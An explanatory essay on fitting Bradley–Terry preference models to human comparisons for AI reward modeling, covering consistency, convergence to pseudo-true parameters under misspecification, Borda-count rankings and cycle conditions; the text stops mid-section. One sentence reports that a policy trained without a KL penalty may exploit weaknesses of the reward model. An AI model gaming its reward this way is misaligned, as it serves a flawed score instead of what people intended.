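# Convergence to the wrong target when a preference model is misspecified

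## Learning scores from comparisons, and what consistency promises

A preference model is a statistical model that gives each item a score and uses the scores of any two items to predict how often people will prefer one to the other. Statisticians have long used such models to rank players from match results. AI developers use them to turn human judgments about a chatbot's answers into a numerical reward, which they then use to train the chatbot. The usual way to fit a preference model is maximum likelihood, which chooses the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Its main attraction is consistency, meaning that with enough data the fitted scores get arbitrarily close to the true ones, provided that the model is correct. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the distribution of the data. Maximum likelihood then generally still converges, but to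 what statisticians call the pseudo-true parameter, which may not be what the developers wanted to learn.

### From comparisons to scores

A preference model learns from comparisons, each a label that records which of two items a person preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments of answers from many language models. Someone asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so it is worth checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. The preference model is given only the prompt, the two answers and which one the person preferred, without the person's reasons or the strength of the preference.

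Some projects ask labelers to rank several answers at once and then break each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four answers gives six comparisons. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) describe in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*.

Over the whole population of labels, item i beats item j at some rate, the win rate p_ij. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each item has a single score r_i and that

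p_ij = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each wins half the time. An answer that leads by 1 wins 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 73% of the time, and leads of 2 and 3 raise that to 88% and 95%. Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929 to evaluate tournament results, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952, according to the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026).

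Solving the formula for the score gap r_i − r_j gives log(p_ij/(1 − p_ij)), the log odds of a win, so scores are measured in units of log odds. These gaps add up. Suppose answer A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. Both gaps are about 1, so the gap from A to C is about 2, and under the model A must beat C about 88% of the time. In general, n items have n(n − 1)/2 win rates, while the model has only n − 1 free numbers, as Fang and colleagues point out. With ten answers, the model has 9 free numbers to fit 45 win rates.

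Human choices would follow this curve under one set of assumptions that Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) give in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Each answer has a fixed true utility. Each labeler perceives that utility plus a personal bias for that answer, and picks the answer with the higher perceived utility. If the difference between a labeler's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the share of labelers who pick i is exactly σ(r_i − r_j). If it follows a normal distribution, the result is the curve in Louis Thurstone's 1927 model instead. In both cases, all the randomness comes from which labeler makes the comparison.

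To fit the scores, write w_ij for the share of all comparisons that fell on the pair i and j, and q_ij for the fraction of those that i won. The average log-likelihood per comparison is

L(r) = Σ w_ij [ q_ij log σ(r_i − r_j) + (1 − q_ij) log σ(r_j − r_i) ],

with the sum running over pairs, and the maximum-likelihood scores are the ones that make L largest. With two items the answer is immediate. If A won 73 comparisons out of 100, the best gap is the one at which σ equals 0.73, which is log(73/27), or 0.99. With more items the gaps constrain one another, and a computer has to adjust all the scores together until L stops rising.

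Only differences between scores enter L. Adding 5 to every score changes no predicted win rate, so comparisons cannot determine the scores' overall level, however many are collected. A reward of 3 is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores, with a lead of 3 corresponding to a 95% win rate. Statisticians fix the level by convention, usually by making the scores sum to zero. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, show that this convention also gives the smallest total variance of the estimated scores. If labelers only compare answers to the same prompt, a different constant can be added for each prompt, so the data cannot determine whether a good poem outscores a good tax calculation.

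League tables and reward models both learn scores from comparisons, but a league table has far more comparisons per item. In Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, the items are the models. Sun and colleagues cite 130 models and over 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in more than 26,000 on average. In reward modeling, the items are individual answers, and each typically appears in only one comparison. Estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N random comparisons, but a typical reward-modeling dataset has only N/2 comparisons for N answers.

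The method works because one function scores every answer, so a comparison between two answers also carries information about similar answers that nobody compared. To build this function, developers take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, the score r(x, y) for prompt x and answer y. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the standard loss for one comparison: −log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer)). The loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. Averaged over the dataset, this loss is the negative log-likelihood, so minimizing it fits a Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood, with the network supplying the scores.

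### From scores to a policy

Developers fit these scores to train language models on them. In the recipe Lambert describes, they first teach a language model to follow instructions, then collect comparisons and fit the reward model, and finally improve the language model by reinforcement learning. In that last stage, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy toward answers that score well. The objective is the average reward minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the model it started from. KL divergence is the average loss in log-likelihood from using one distribution when the data follow another. Here it measures how far the policy has moved, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, Liu and colleagues explain, a policy may drift far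 from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model. The free constant for each prompt does no harm at this stage, since it raises the reward of every answer to that prompt equally.

Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and fits the policy to the comparisons in one step. It still uses maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry formula, with the scores expressed through the policy's own probabilities. Learning from comparisons is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

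### What consistency means

An estimator is a rule for turning data into an estimate. It is consistent for a quantity if, as the data grow without limit, the chance that the estimate misses that quantity by more than any fixed margin, however small, goes to zero. Calling an estimator consistent is therefore incomplete without saying which quantity it is consistent for.

If two answers have a true score gap of 1, the gap estimated from 100 independent labels has a standard error of about 0.23, so an estimate of 0.8 or 1.2 would be unsurprising. The standard error falls to 0.023 with 10,000 labels and to 0.002 with a million.

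The standard theorem extends this to many items. Suppose the labels are independent and follow the Bradley–Terry model with true scores r*, the set of items stays fixed, and a chain of compared pairs connects any item to any other. Then, as the number of comparisons on every linked pair grows without limit, the maximum-likelihood scores converge to r*, up to the added constant. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) restates this result. Wu and colleagues trace an early proof to Otto Dykstra in 1960 and give a short one themselves, which goes roughly as follows.

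By the law of large numbers, the observed shares and win fractions converge to their population values, so q_ij approaches p_ij. The maximum-likelihood scores depend continuously on those fractions, so they converge to the scores that maximize L when the true win rates p_ij replace the observed ones. For a single pair, p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q) is largest when the predicted rate q equals the true rate p. The steps so far don't require the Bradley–Terry model to be true, but if it is, the scores r* make the predicted and true rates equal for every pair at once, so no other scores can do better.

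The proof requires a unique, finite set of best-fitting scores. An answer that has won every comparison has no finite best score, because raising its score always raises the likelihood. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that a unique finite solution exists exactly when, for every way of splitting the answers into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, every win rate lies strictly between 0 and 1, so when the comparisons connect all the answers, this condition will almost certainly hold once enough data has been collected.

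The theorem works well in practice when its assumptions hold, even for pairs that nobody compared. Han and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 124,005 professional tennis matches among 1,076 players and treated the fitted scores as the truth. They then used those scores to simulate results for the same schedule of matches, and estimated the scores again from the simulated results. For nine selected pairs of players, four of whom had never met, the nominal 95% confidence intervals covered the true gap in scores 93.6% to 96.4% of the time. The gap between two players who have never met can be estimated through chains of common opponents. Han and colleagues also prove that the estimates of all the gaps can still converge together when the number of items grows too. For scores within a bounded range, this happens if the minimum probability that labelers compare any given pair, multiplied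 by the number of items n, grows faster than (log n)².

Versions of the theorem exist for reward models. Zhu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and answer, and that labels follow Bradley–Terry. The error in the fitted weights then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the labels halves the error. Sun and colleagues study neural network reward models and conclude that with enough comparisons the estimate "converges to the real reward value up to an additive constant". Their proof assumes that the true reward is a smooth function of a known numerical representation of the text, and that training ends close to the best fit the network can reach.

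Both results concern the scores. A policy that always picks the top-scoring answer is less reliable, because an answer with few comparisons can score highest by luck. Zhu and colleagues show cases where such a policy's expected reward is at least 0.1 below that of the best policy, however many comparisons are collected. They fix this by lowering the scores of answers that the data cover poorly.

### The argument from consistency

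These theorems suggest a reassuring line of thought about training on human preferences. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model for some scores r*.
2. The class of score functions that the developers fit contains r*.
3. The compared pairs link all the items.
4. The scores r* are the intended quantity, that is, what the designers want to learn.

Therefore, enough comparisons will yield the intended quantity.

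If the argument is sound, a badly trained reward model's errors come from too few labels, and developers should fix them by buying more.

For a fixed list of items, each with its own free score, premise 2 follows from premise 1. For a reward model, premise 2 is a substantive additional assumption. Zhu and colleagues make it by assuming that the reward is linear in known features.

Premise 3 is the easiest to check, since the developers know which pairs they showed to labelers. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) notes that if the items fall into two groups with no comparison between them, no amount of data can rank an item in one group against an item in the other. This separation is normal and mostly harmless for answers to different prompts. The links that matter are those among answers to the same prompt, and a shared score function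 can supply some of them through features that the answers have in common. But the linear theorem bounds the error only along the feature differences that appear in the compared pairs.

The consistency theorem assumes premises 1 to 3 but not premise 4. In the proof, r* is just the parameter that generated the labels, so the result would still hold if the labelers had rewarded flattery, as long as their choices followed the Bradley–Terry model. The field's terminology tends to obscure this. Zhu and colleagues call r* the ground-truth reward and Sun and colleagues refer to an oracle utility, both of which imply premise 4. But designers might want any of several targets, such as the judgment people would reach after careful thought or the average utility of an answer across everyone it affects. Liu and colleagues treat the choice of target as an open problem for statistics. They write that once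 labelers differ, someone has to decide whether to estimate an average utility, a subgroup's utility, a personal utility for each user, or a robust aggregate, and then work out whether sparse and conflicting comparisons can identify it.

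## Where maximum likelihood converges when the model is false

The consistency theorem requires labels that follow the model exactly, which few statisticians expect of real data. Shalizi, in *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, grants that somebody may once have written down a completely correct model, but thinks it would be stupid to assume that this is common. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, asked whether the estimator still converges when the model is false, and whether the limit means anything. Under fairly mild conditions, it converges to the parameter value whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the data's distribution, though whether that value is worth knowing depends on the case.

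### Two coins modeled as one

Coin 1 lands heads 90% of the time and coin 2 lands heads 30% of the time. Someone flips them equally often and records which coin was flipped each time and how it landed. A statistician who believes the coins are identical fits a model in which both land heads with the same probability θ, so no value of θ makes the model true.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of θ is the overall fraction of heads, which tends to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. After 10,000 flips the estimate will usually be within 0.01 of 0.6, and more flips tend to bring it closer, even though neither coin lands heads 60% of the time.

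If coin 1 instead gets 80% of the flips, the estimate tends to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, even though the coins are the same. If the model were true, with both coins at 0.6, the mix of flips would not affect the limit.

### Why the limit is the closest model

The general result takes only a few lines to derive. Let g be the distribution of the data and f(x|θ) the probability that the model gives to an observation x. After m independent observations, the average log-likelihood is

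L_m(θ) = (1/m) Σ log f(X_i|θ).

Hold θ fixed. The terms of the sum are then independent draws of one random quantity, so by the law of large numbers their average tends to its expected value, E[log f(X|θ)]. The expectation runs over the data's distribution g, since the data and not the model produce the observations. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, then adds and subtracts log g(X):

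E[log f(X|θ)] = E[log g(X)] − KL(g‖f_θ), where KL(g‖f_θ) = E[log (g(X)/f(X|θ))].

The first term on the right measures how unpredictable the data are and doesn't involve θ, so the θ with the highest expected log-likelihood is the one with the smallest KL divergence. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If the model is true, the minimum is zero and lies at the true parameter, as in the ordinary consistency theorem. Otherwise, it is above zero and lies at the pseudo-true parameter, θ*.

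Hjort (1990), in *Estimating the logistic regression equation when the model is incorrect*, prefers the name "least false" parameter. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns against treating this parameter as a second-best substitute, because the procedure was estimating it all along.

White credits Berk and Peter Huber, who seem to have reached the consistency question first and independently. Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) dealt with Bayesian estimates. In 1967, Huber gave very general conditions under which maximum likelihood converges even when the model is false. Hirotugu Akaike, in 1973, treated maximum likelihood as a way to estimate the minimizer of KL divergence. White's paper combined these ideas and added tests for misspecification and standard errors that remain valid under it.

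For the coins, the divergence to minimize is an average over the two coins, weighted by their shares of the flips. Hjort derives the same formula for logistic regression. With w_k for the share of coin k and p_k for its heads probability,

K(θ) = Σ w_k D(p_k‖θ), where D(p‖θ) = p log(p/θ) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − θ)).

Its slope simplifies to

K′(θ) = (θ − Σ w_k p_k) / (θ(1 − θ)).

The slope is negative when θ is below the weighted mean of the heads probabilities and positive when θ is above it, so the weighted mean is the only minimum. When the coins are flipped equally often, K is 0.225 at θ = 0.5, 0.205 at 0.6 and 0.228 at 0.7.

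The likelihood alone is little help in detecting misfit. At the minimum, θ = 0.6, the average loss (minus the log-likelihood) tends to 0.673 per flip, of which 0.468 comes from the randomness of the coins and 0.205 from treating them as one coin. The statistician sees only the total, and a single coin with a heads probability of 0.6 would produce the same total through randomness alone.

Comparing models is easier, because the randomness term is the same for all of them and cancels. Akaike's information criterion depends on this cancellation. The lecture notes *Model Selection* describe it as an estimate of expected KL divergence, up to that unknown constant term, with a penalty for each parameter. The criterion can favor a two-coin model over a one-coin model, but if both are false, it can't measure how far the better one is from the truth.

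### The direction of the divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the closest θ depends on the direction in which the divergence is measured. Maximum likelihood averages the log ratio over the data. Averaging over the model's own predictions would instead minimize Σ w_k D(θ‖p_k), giving the θ whose log odds equal the weighted mean of the coins' log odds. That θ is 0.66 with equal flips and 0.83 with the 80/20 split, compared with 0.6 and 0.78 under maximum likelihood.

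The difference grows in extreme cases. If coin 1 is replaced with a coin that always lands heads, and the two coins are flipped equally often, the maximum likelihood estimate tends to 0.65. It cannot tend to 1, because coin 2 sometimes lands tails, and θ = 1 gives tails a log-likelihood of minus infinity. Minimizing the reversed divergence gives θ = 1, because any lower value assigns some probability to tails from coin 1, which never lands tails, and this makes the divergence infinite.

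Maximum likelihood therefore penalizes a model far more for assigning almost no probability to outcomes that occur than for assigning probability to outcomes that don't. It tends to produce a compromise that covers all the data, even one that describes none of the data well. For example, a bell curve of fixed width fitted to two equal and widely separated clusters is centered in the empty space between them.

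### What the compromise preserves, and what it depends on

Hjort shows that in logistic regression, the gap between the true and fitted probabilities at the least false parameter averages to zero over the data. The average is still zero if each gap is multiplied by any one of the covariates, the measured variables used as predictors. The fitted probabilities can meet these conditions and still be badly wrong at every point.

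A hypothetical drug cures 20% of patients at dose 0, 80% at dose 1 and 20% at dose 2. One laboratory tests the three doses equally often and fits a logistic curve in the dose. As the number of patients grows, the fitted slope tends to zero and the predicted cure rate to 40% at every dose. This is the maximum likelihood limit because the gaps between the true and predicted rates (−20, +40 and −20 percentage points) sum to zero, both before and after each is multiplied by its dose. Another laboratory tests only doses 0 and 1, and its slope tends to 2.77 in log odds per unit of dose. The two estimates converge to different limits, so testing more patients would not reconcile them. Hjort notes that two laboratories studying the same phenomenon at different test points are estimating different parameters unless the logistic model holds exactly.

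### When convergence fails

The derivation above used the law of large numbers at one value of θ at a time, but the maximum depends on all values at once. The argument therefore needs uniform convergence, meaning that for large m the whole curve L_m lies within a small distance ε of its limit, L_∞. Since the estimate θ̂ maximizes L_m, L_m(θ̂) is at least L_m(θ*). Replacing L_m with L_∞ changes each side by at most ε, so L_∞(θ̂) is at least L_∞(θ*) − 2ε. Thus θ̂ nearly maximizes L_∞, and if L_∞ is close to its maximum only near θ*, then θ̂ must be near θ*.

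Some common models lack uniform convergence. One example is a model that describes people's heights as a mixture of two bell curves whose widths are free. If one curve is centered on a single person's height and its width shrinks toward zero, the density at that height grows without limit, while the other curve still gives everyone else a reasonable density. The likelihood has an infinite spike like this for every person in the sample, so it has no maximum. Yet at each fixed setting of the parameters, the average log-likelihood converges by the law of large numbers. Setting a minimum width for the curves removes the spikes.

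Estimates can also diverge to infinity. Textbook theorems often prevent this by confining the parameters to a closed and bounded set. Logistic regression doesn't need this restriction because its log-likelihood is concave, meaning that it curves downward everywhere. If a concave function is lower a short way from its peak in every direction, it must keep falling beyond that. So once L_m resembles L_∞ near θ*, it cannot have a higher peak far away. Hjort's consistency theorem assumes little more than that the covariates have a finite mean. The same argument applies to the Bradley–Terry model, which is a form of logistic regression. It fails when the covariates predict the outcome perfectly, as when one answer wins every comparison.

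The theorem is harder to apply to neural reward models because their log-likelihood is not concave in the network's weights, and many different weights compute the same scores. It can at most describe where the predictions converge, and only if training finds the best fit the network can reach.

The last condition is that the minimizer is unique. Suppose a coin is fair, but the model allows only θ = 0.3 or θ = 0.7, which are equally far from the truth. The estimate is 0.7 when heads are ahead and 0.3 when tails are ahead, and the lead changes infinitely often, so the estimate never converges. Rublík (1995), in *On Consistency of the MLE*, proves the weaker result that, even in such cases, the distance from the estimate to the set of best-fitting parameters tends to zero. Bradley–Terry scores have a harmless tie of this kind, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted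 probabilities unchanged.

### A prior does not repair the model

A Bayesian statistician starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible parameter values, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on the same KL minimizer that maximum likelihood converges to, so even a prior that contains good information cannot correct a false model.

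For any two values of θ, the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by e raised to m times the gap in average log-likelihood. That gap tends to the difference in KL divergence. With equal flips of the two coins, the gap in favor of 0.6 over 0.5 is 0.020, so 1,000 flips would multiply the odds in favor of 0.6 by about 560 million. A statistician who at first favored 0.5 by a million to one would then favor 0.6 by about 560 to one.

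Someone else might start with a prior equivalent to having seen 90 heads in 100 flips, which puts θ near 0.9. After 10,000 new flips with 6,000 heads, the posterior mean is 6,090/10,100, or 0.603. The 95% posterior interval runs from 0.593 to 0.613, so this person is now almost certain of a value that neither coin has.

Hjort states the corresponding result for logistic regression. For any prior density with a finite mean, the difference between the posterior mean and the maximum-likelihood estimate becomes negligible even relative to their sampling error, whether or not the model is true. The prior can still matter by excluding values. A prior that excludes everything below 0.7 would leave the coin estimate at 0.7, the closest value still allowed. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extend the result to models with infinitely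 many parameters, where the posterior again gathers near the points that minimize KL divergence among those the prior allows.

When several parameter values fit equally well, the posterior may never settle. Berk showed that it is in general confined to a set that may contain several points, and that it need not converge to a stable distribution over them. In the earlier example, the coin is fair but the model allows only 0.3 or 0.7. After 10,000 flips, a gap of 100 between heads and tails is ordinary, yet it makes the posterior odds more than 10^36 to one. The posterior then puts almost all its weight on one value, determined by chance, even though both fit equally badly. A blog post titled *likelihood ratio model selection* (2020) calls this Berk's paradox. Berk's later paper, *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), gives conditions under which the posterior does converge to a single point even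 when the model is false.

All these results concern a prior over the parameters of a model that the statistician takes to be true. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, consider a Bayesian who admits the model may be false and wants to learn a quantity that exists independently of it, such as the average effect of a treatment. They study models linear in that quantity and assume the data's distribution is known exactly, so there is no sampling error. Among the priors they examine, beliefs about the true quantity concentrate on the pseudo-true value only when the prior treats misspecification as negligible. Small changes to such a prior can prevent this concentration, and people who disagree about how the model fails will then continue to disagree however much data they see.

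If two coins are flipped equally often, 60% of all the flips land heads, and nobody recorded which coin was used for each flip, then coin 1's heads probability could be anything from 0.2 to 1. Centering one's beliefs on 0.6 makes sense only for someone who already thinks the coins are nearly alike. Andrews and colleagues add that data can put a lower limit on how wrong a model is, but not an upper limit.

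### What a false model can still get right

White wrote that the estimator's limit "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest". A false model can still be partly true, and for certain models and quantities the true parts are enough to estimate the quantity consistently.

Maximum likelihood can recover the true mean even when the model is false. Suppose that the wait for a bus is equally likely to be any length from 0 to 20 minutes, and an analyst fits an exponential distribution, in which short waits are the most common and very long ones are possible. The maximum-likelihood rate for this model, derived in the Stanford notes, is one divided by the average wait, so the fitted mean tends to the true mean of 10 minutes. Other predictions are wrong. For example, the fitted model gives a 14% chance of waiting more than 20 minutes, which never happens.

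Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux (1984), in *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods*, prove a necessary and sufficient condition for recovering means in this way. The model has to express the mean correctly as a function of the covariates, and the assumed distribution has to come from a linear exponential family. In such a family, the log-probability of an outcome x when the mean is μ has the form

A(μ) + B(x) + C(μ)x.

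Normal distributions with a fixed variance, Poisson counts, exponential waiting times and coin flips all have this form. It works because, after taking the expectation over the data, the term B(x) doesn't involve μ and the rest depends on the data only through their true mean. So the best μ is the same as if the data had come from the member of the family with that mean, where ordinary consistency applies.

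The theorem gives preference models little protection. A comparison has two outcomes, so its mean is the win rate, and the win rate determines its whole distribution. A model can therefore be wrong about a single comparison only if its formula for the win rate is wrong, and the theorem assumes that formula is correct. The one-coin model violates this assumption because it uses one mean where there are two. The theorem does allow dependence between labels. If one person's labels tend to be wrong together, the estimates still converge as the number of labelers grows, provided that the win-rate formula is correct.

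Another group of results concerns the link function, the curve that turns a weighted sum of covariates into a probability. An analyst might fit the logistic curve when the data follow the normal one. Paul Ruud gave conditions in 1983 under which the fitted weights still converge to a common multiple of the true weights, so that their relative sizes are right. Li and Duan, in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, published a general version in 1989. They let the true curve have any shape and require that

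1. the outcome depends on the covariates only through one weighted sum, s;
2. the loss that the analyst minimizes is convex in the fitted sum and has a proper minimum on average;
3. the average of any other weighted sum of the covariates, among cases with the same s, is a linear function of s.

The logistic loss meets the convexity requirement. The condition on averages holds for normally distributed covariates, and more generally for elliptical distributions, whose contours of equal density are ellipses.

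The proof takes any candidate set of weights and replaces its predictions for cases with the same s by their average. Because the loss is convex and the outcome depends only on s, this cannot raise the expected loss. By condition 3, the average is a constant plus a multiple of s, the true weighted sum. So some multiple of the true weights does at least as well as any candidate. *Variable Screenings in Binary Response Regressions with Multivariate Normal Predictors* (2014) derives the size of the multiple for two-outcome data with normal covariates. The multiple need not be positive unless the true curve rises, and it was zero in the example of the drug that works only at the middle dose.

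The condition on averages is demanding, and Ruud considered his own assumption too restrictive to apply generally. Covariates that count or flag features of a text will often violate it. For example, labelers might value cited sources and worked examples equally, so that the answer with more of them combined wins 80% of the time, however large its lead. Suppose the dataset has equal numbers of three kinds of comparison, in which one answer leads by one source, by two examples, or by one of each. The average lead in sources is then 1 among pairs with a combined lead of one, and 0.5 among pairs with a combined lead of two. If the relationship were linear, the second average would be 2.

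A logistic model that gives each feature its own weight then converges to weights of about 1.1 per source and 0.62 per example. It predicts win rates of 75%, 78% and 85%, but the true rate is 80% in all three cases. A developer who read the weights as the labelers' values would conclude that the labelers value a source nearly twice as much as an example, when they value the two equally.

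## What scores a Bradley–Terry fit settles on

Suppose labelers compare three answers to the same prompt. A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. No Bradley–Terry scores reproduce these win rates. Under the model, log odds add, so odds multiply. A's odds against B are 1.5 to 1 and B's odds against C are 9 to 1, so A's odds against C would have to be 13.5 to 1. That is a win rate of 93%, but A beats C only 60% of the time.

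If labelers see the three pairs equally often, the maximum-likelihood scores converge to 0.29 for A, 0.44 for B and −0.73 for C. B gets the highest score because it wins the most comparisons in total, even though A beats both of the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use these win rates in one of their proofs in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

### A sum of divergences, one for each pair

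Each pair of answers behaves like one of the coins in the previous section, with the win rate p_ij in place of the probability of heads. With unlimited data, the average loss (minus the log-likelihood) is therefore

Σ w_ij H(p_ij) + Σ w_ij D(p_ij‖σ(r_i − r_j)),

where both sums run over pairs. H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) measures the randomness of the labels, and D is the KL divergence between two coins. As before, only the second sum depends on the scores, so the fit minimizes it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove this decomposition for datasets with many prompts, where the sums run over prompts as well. It also holds for neural reward models, except that the network can produce only some sets of scores.

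Because of the weights w_ij, the fit is more likely to have a large error on a rare pair than on a common one. A pair that labelers never see has zero weight, so its prediction depends entirely on the other comparisons.

In the example, the divergences at the fitted scores are 0.037 for A and B, 0.044 for A and C, and 0.062 for B and C, an average of 0.048. Giving all three answers the same score would raise the average to 0.136. But the lowest average with A and B tied is 0.049, so ranking B first improves the likelihood only slightly.

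### Predicted wins equal actual wins

To find the minimum, take the derivative of the loss with respect to one score. The derivative of D(p‖σ(x)) with respect to x is σ(x) − p, so raising r_i changes the loss at the rate

Σ_j w_ij [σ(r_i − r_j) − p_ij].

At the minimum this is zero for every item, which gives

Σ_j w_ij σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ_j w_ij p_ij.

The left side is the share of all comparisons that the model predicts item i will win, and the right side is the share it actually won. At the fitted scores, each item's predicted wins therefore equal its actual wins. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, credit this condition to a 1979 paper by Fienberg. The loss is convex, so any scores that meet the condition minimize it.

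The condition constrains totals and not individual pairs, as the example shows:

| Pair | Actual win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60.0% | 46.4% |
| A over C | 60.0% | 73.6% |
| B over C | 90.0% | 76.4% |

For each answer, the two predicted win rates add up to the same total as the two actual ones: 120% for A, 130% for B and 50% for C. But every individual prediction is wrong by 13.6 percentage points. A does better against B than the model predicts, B does better against C, and C does better against A, so each answer's two errors cancel when its win rates are added.

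For a given set of weights, the scores depend on the win rates only through each item's total wins. A second population of labelers might prefer B to A 60% of the time, A to C 80% of the time, and B to C 70% of the time. The totals for A, B and C would again be 120%, 130% and 50%, so the fitted scores would be identical. Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell whether A or B wins more often when labelers compare them directly.

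The condition is weaker for a reward model because it does not set each answer's score independently. If the score is a weighted sum of features, Hjort's result for logistic regression applies, and the predicted and observed totals match for each feature rather than for each answer. For example, if length is a feature and winning answers are on average 40 words longer than losing ones, the fitted model predicts exactly that average difference.

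### Equal sampling ranks items by Borda count

Now suppose that labelers compare every pair equally often. The weights cancel, leaving

Σ_{j≠i} σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ_{j≠i} p_ij.

The right side, divided by n − 1, is item i's average win rate against the other items. This average is the item's Borda count, named after a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores put the items in the same order as their Borda counts. They credit similar earlier results to Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal (2014).

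A short proof starts by adding 1/2 to both sides. Since σ(0) = 1/2, this fills in the missing term on the left, where item i meets itself. The left side is then S(r_i), where

S(x) = Σ_j σ(x − r_j)

and the sum includes every item. S is the same function for all items, and it increases with x. An item with a higher Borda count therefore has a higher value of S, and so a higher score. The argument also works if the developers add a penalty on the squares of the scores, because the penalty only adds another increasing term.

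The theorem gives the order of the scores but not the gaps between them. It requires labelers to see every pair equally often, because otherwise the same win rates can produce a different order.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colors. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Across all the pairs, red gets seven votes, blue six and green two. A Bradley–Terry fit gives red the highest score, although three of the five people like blue best.

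If red and blue were the only options, blue would win 60% of the comparisons and score 0.41 higher than red. Once green is included, red scores 0.30 higher than blue, even though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. Nobody prefers green to red, so red gets five votes against green, while blue gets only three. These votes count toward red's and blue's totals.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider both results defects. They want a method that picks the majority's favorite and whose choice between two options doesn't depend on a third. There is a case for red, though, because everyone ranks it first or second, while two of the five people rank blue last. Developers might reasonably want either kind of winner, but fitting a Bradley–Terry model to equally sampled pairs gives them the Borda winner, whether or not they intended that.

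### When some scores fit perfectly

Let ℓ_ij be the log odds that i beats j, so ℓ_ji = −ℓ_ij. The Bradley–Terry model is exactly right when there are scores with r_i − r_j = ℓ_ij for every compared pair. Xing (2026) states in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that, when the comparisons connect all the items and no win rate is 0 or 1, such scores exist if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle of compared pairs.

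If the scores exist, the log odds around a cycle from A to B to C and back to A sum to (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A), which is zero. Conversely, if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle, we can construct the scores by giving one item a score of 0 and every other item the sum of the log odds along some path from it to the first item. All paths from an item give it the same score, because if two paths gave different scores, going out along one and back along the other would be a cycle with a nonzero sum.

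Score differences, like changes in altitude, sum to zero around any loop. In the opening example, the log-odds from A to B to C and back to A sum to 0.41 + 2.20 − 0.41 = 2.20, so no set of scores fits them exactly.

The condition can fail even when the majorities are consistent. In that example the majorities are transitive, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and A ahead of C, but A's lead over C is too small. When labelers compare every pair among ten answers, the condition requires 36 independent cycle sums to be zero, one for each win rate beyond the nine that the scores can match.

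Sparse data can satisfy the condition trivially. If each prompt has only two answers, there are no cycles, and scores fitted separately for each answer can match any win rates strictly between 0 and 1. The data then contain no evidence about whether the log-odds of preference would add up if a third answer were included. A reward model can still fit such data badly, because it has to score all the answers with one function.

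When the condition holds, the weights no longer affect the limit, but the scores can still include a bias. Xing gives the example of labelers who systematically favor familiar formats. If this preference adds a fixed amount to the log odds of each answer in a familiar format, the cycle sums stay at zero.

### Drawing winners and losers independently

Pukdee and colleagues give an equivalent condition in terms of how someone could build the dataset. Suppose that, for each prompt, one source supplies the winning answers and another supplies the losing answers, and that the two draws are independent. Then the win rates follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and an answer's score is

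r(y) = log [p₊(y)/p₋(y)],

where p₊(y) and p₋(y) are the probabilities that the winning source and the losing source produce answer y.

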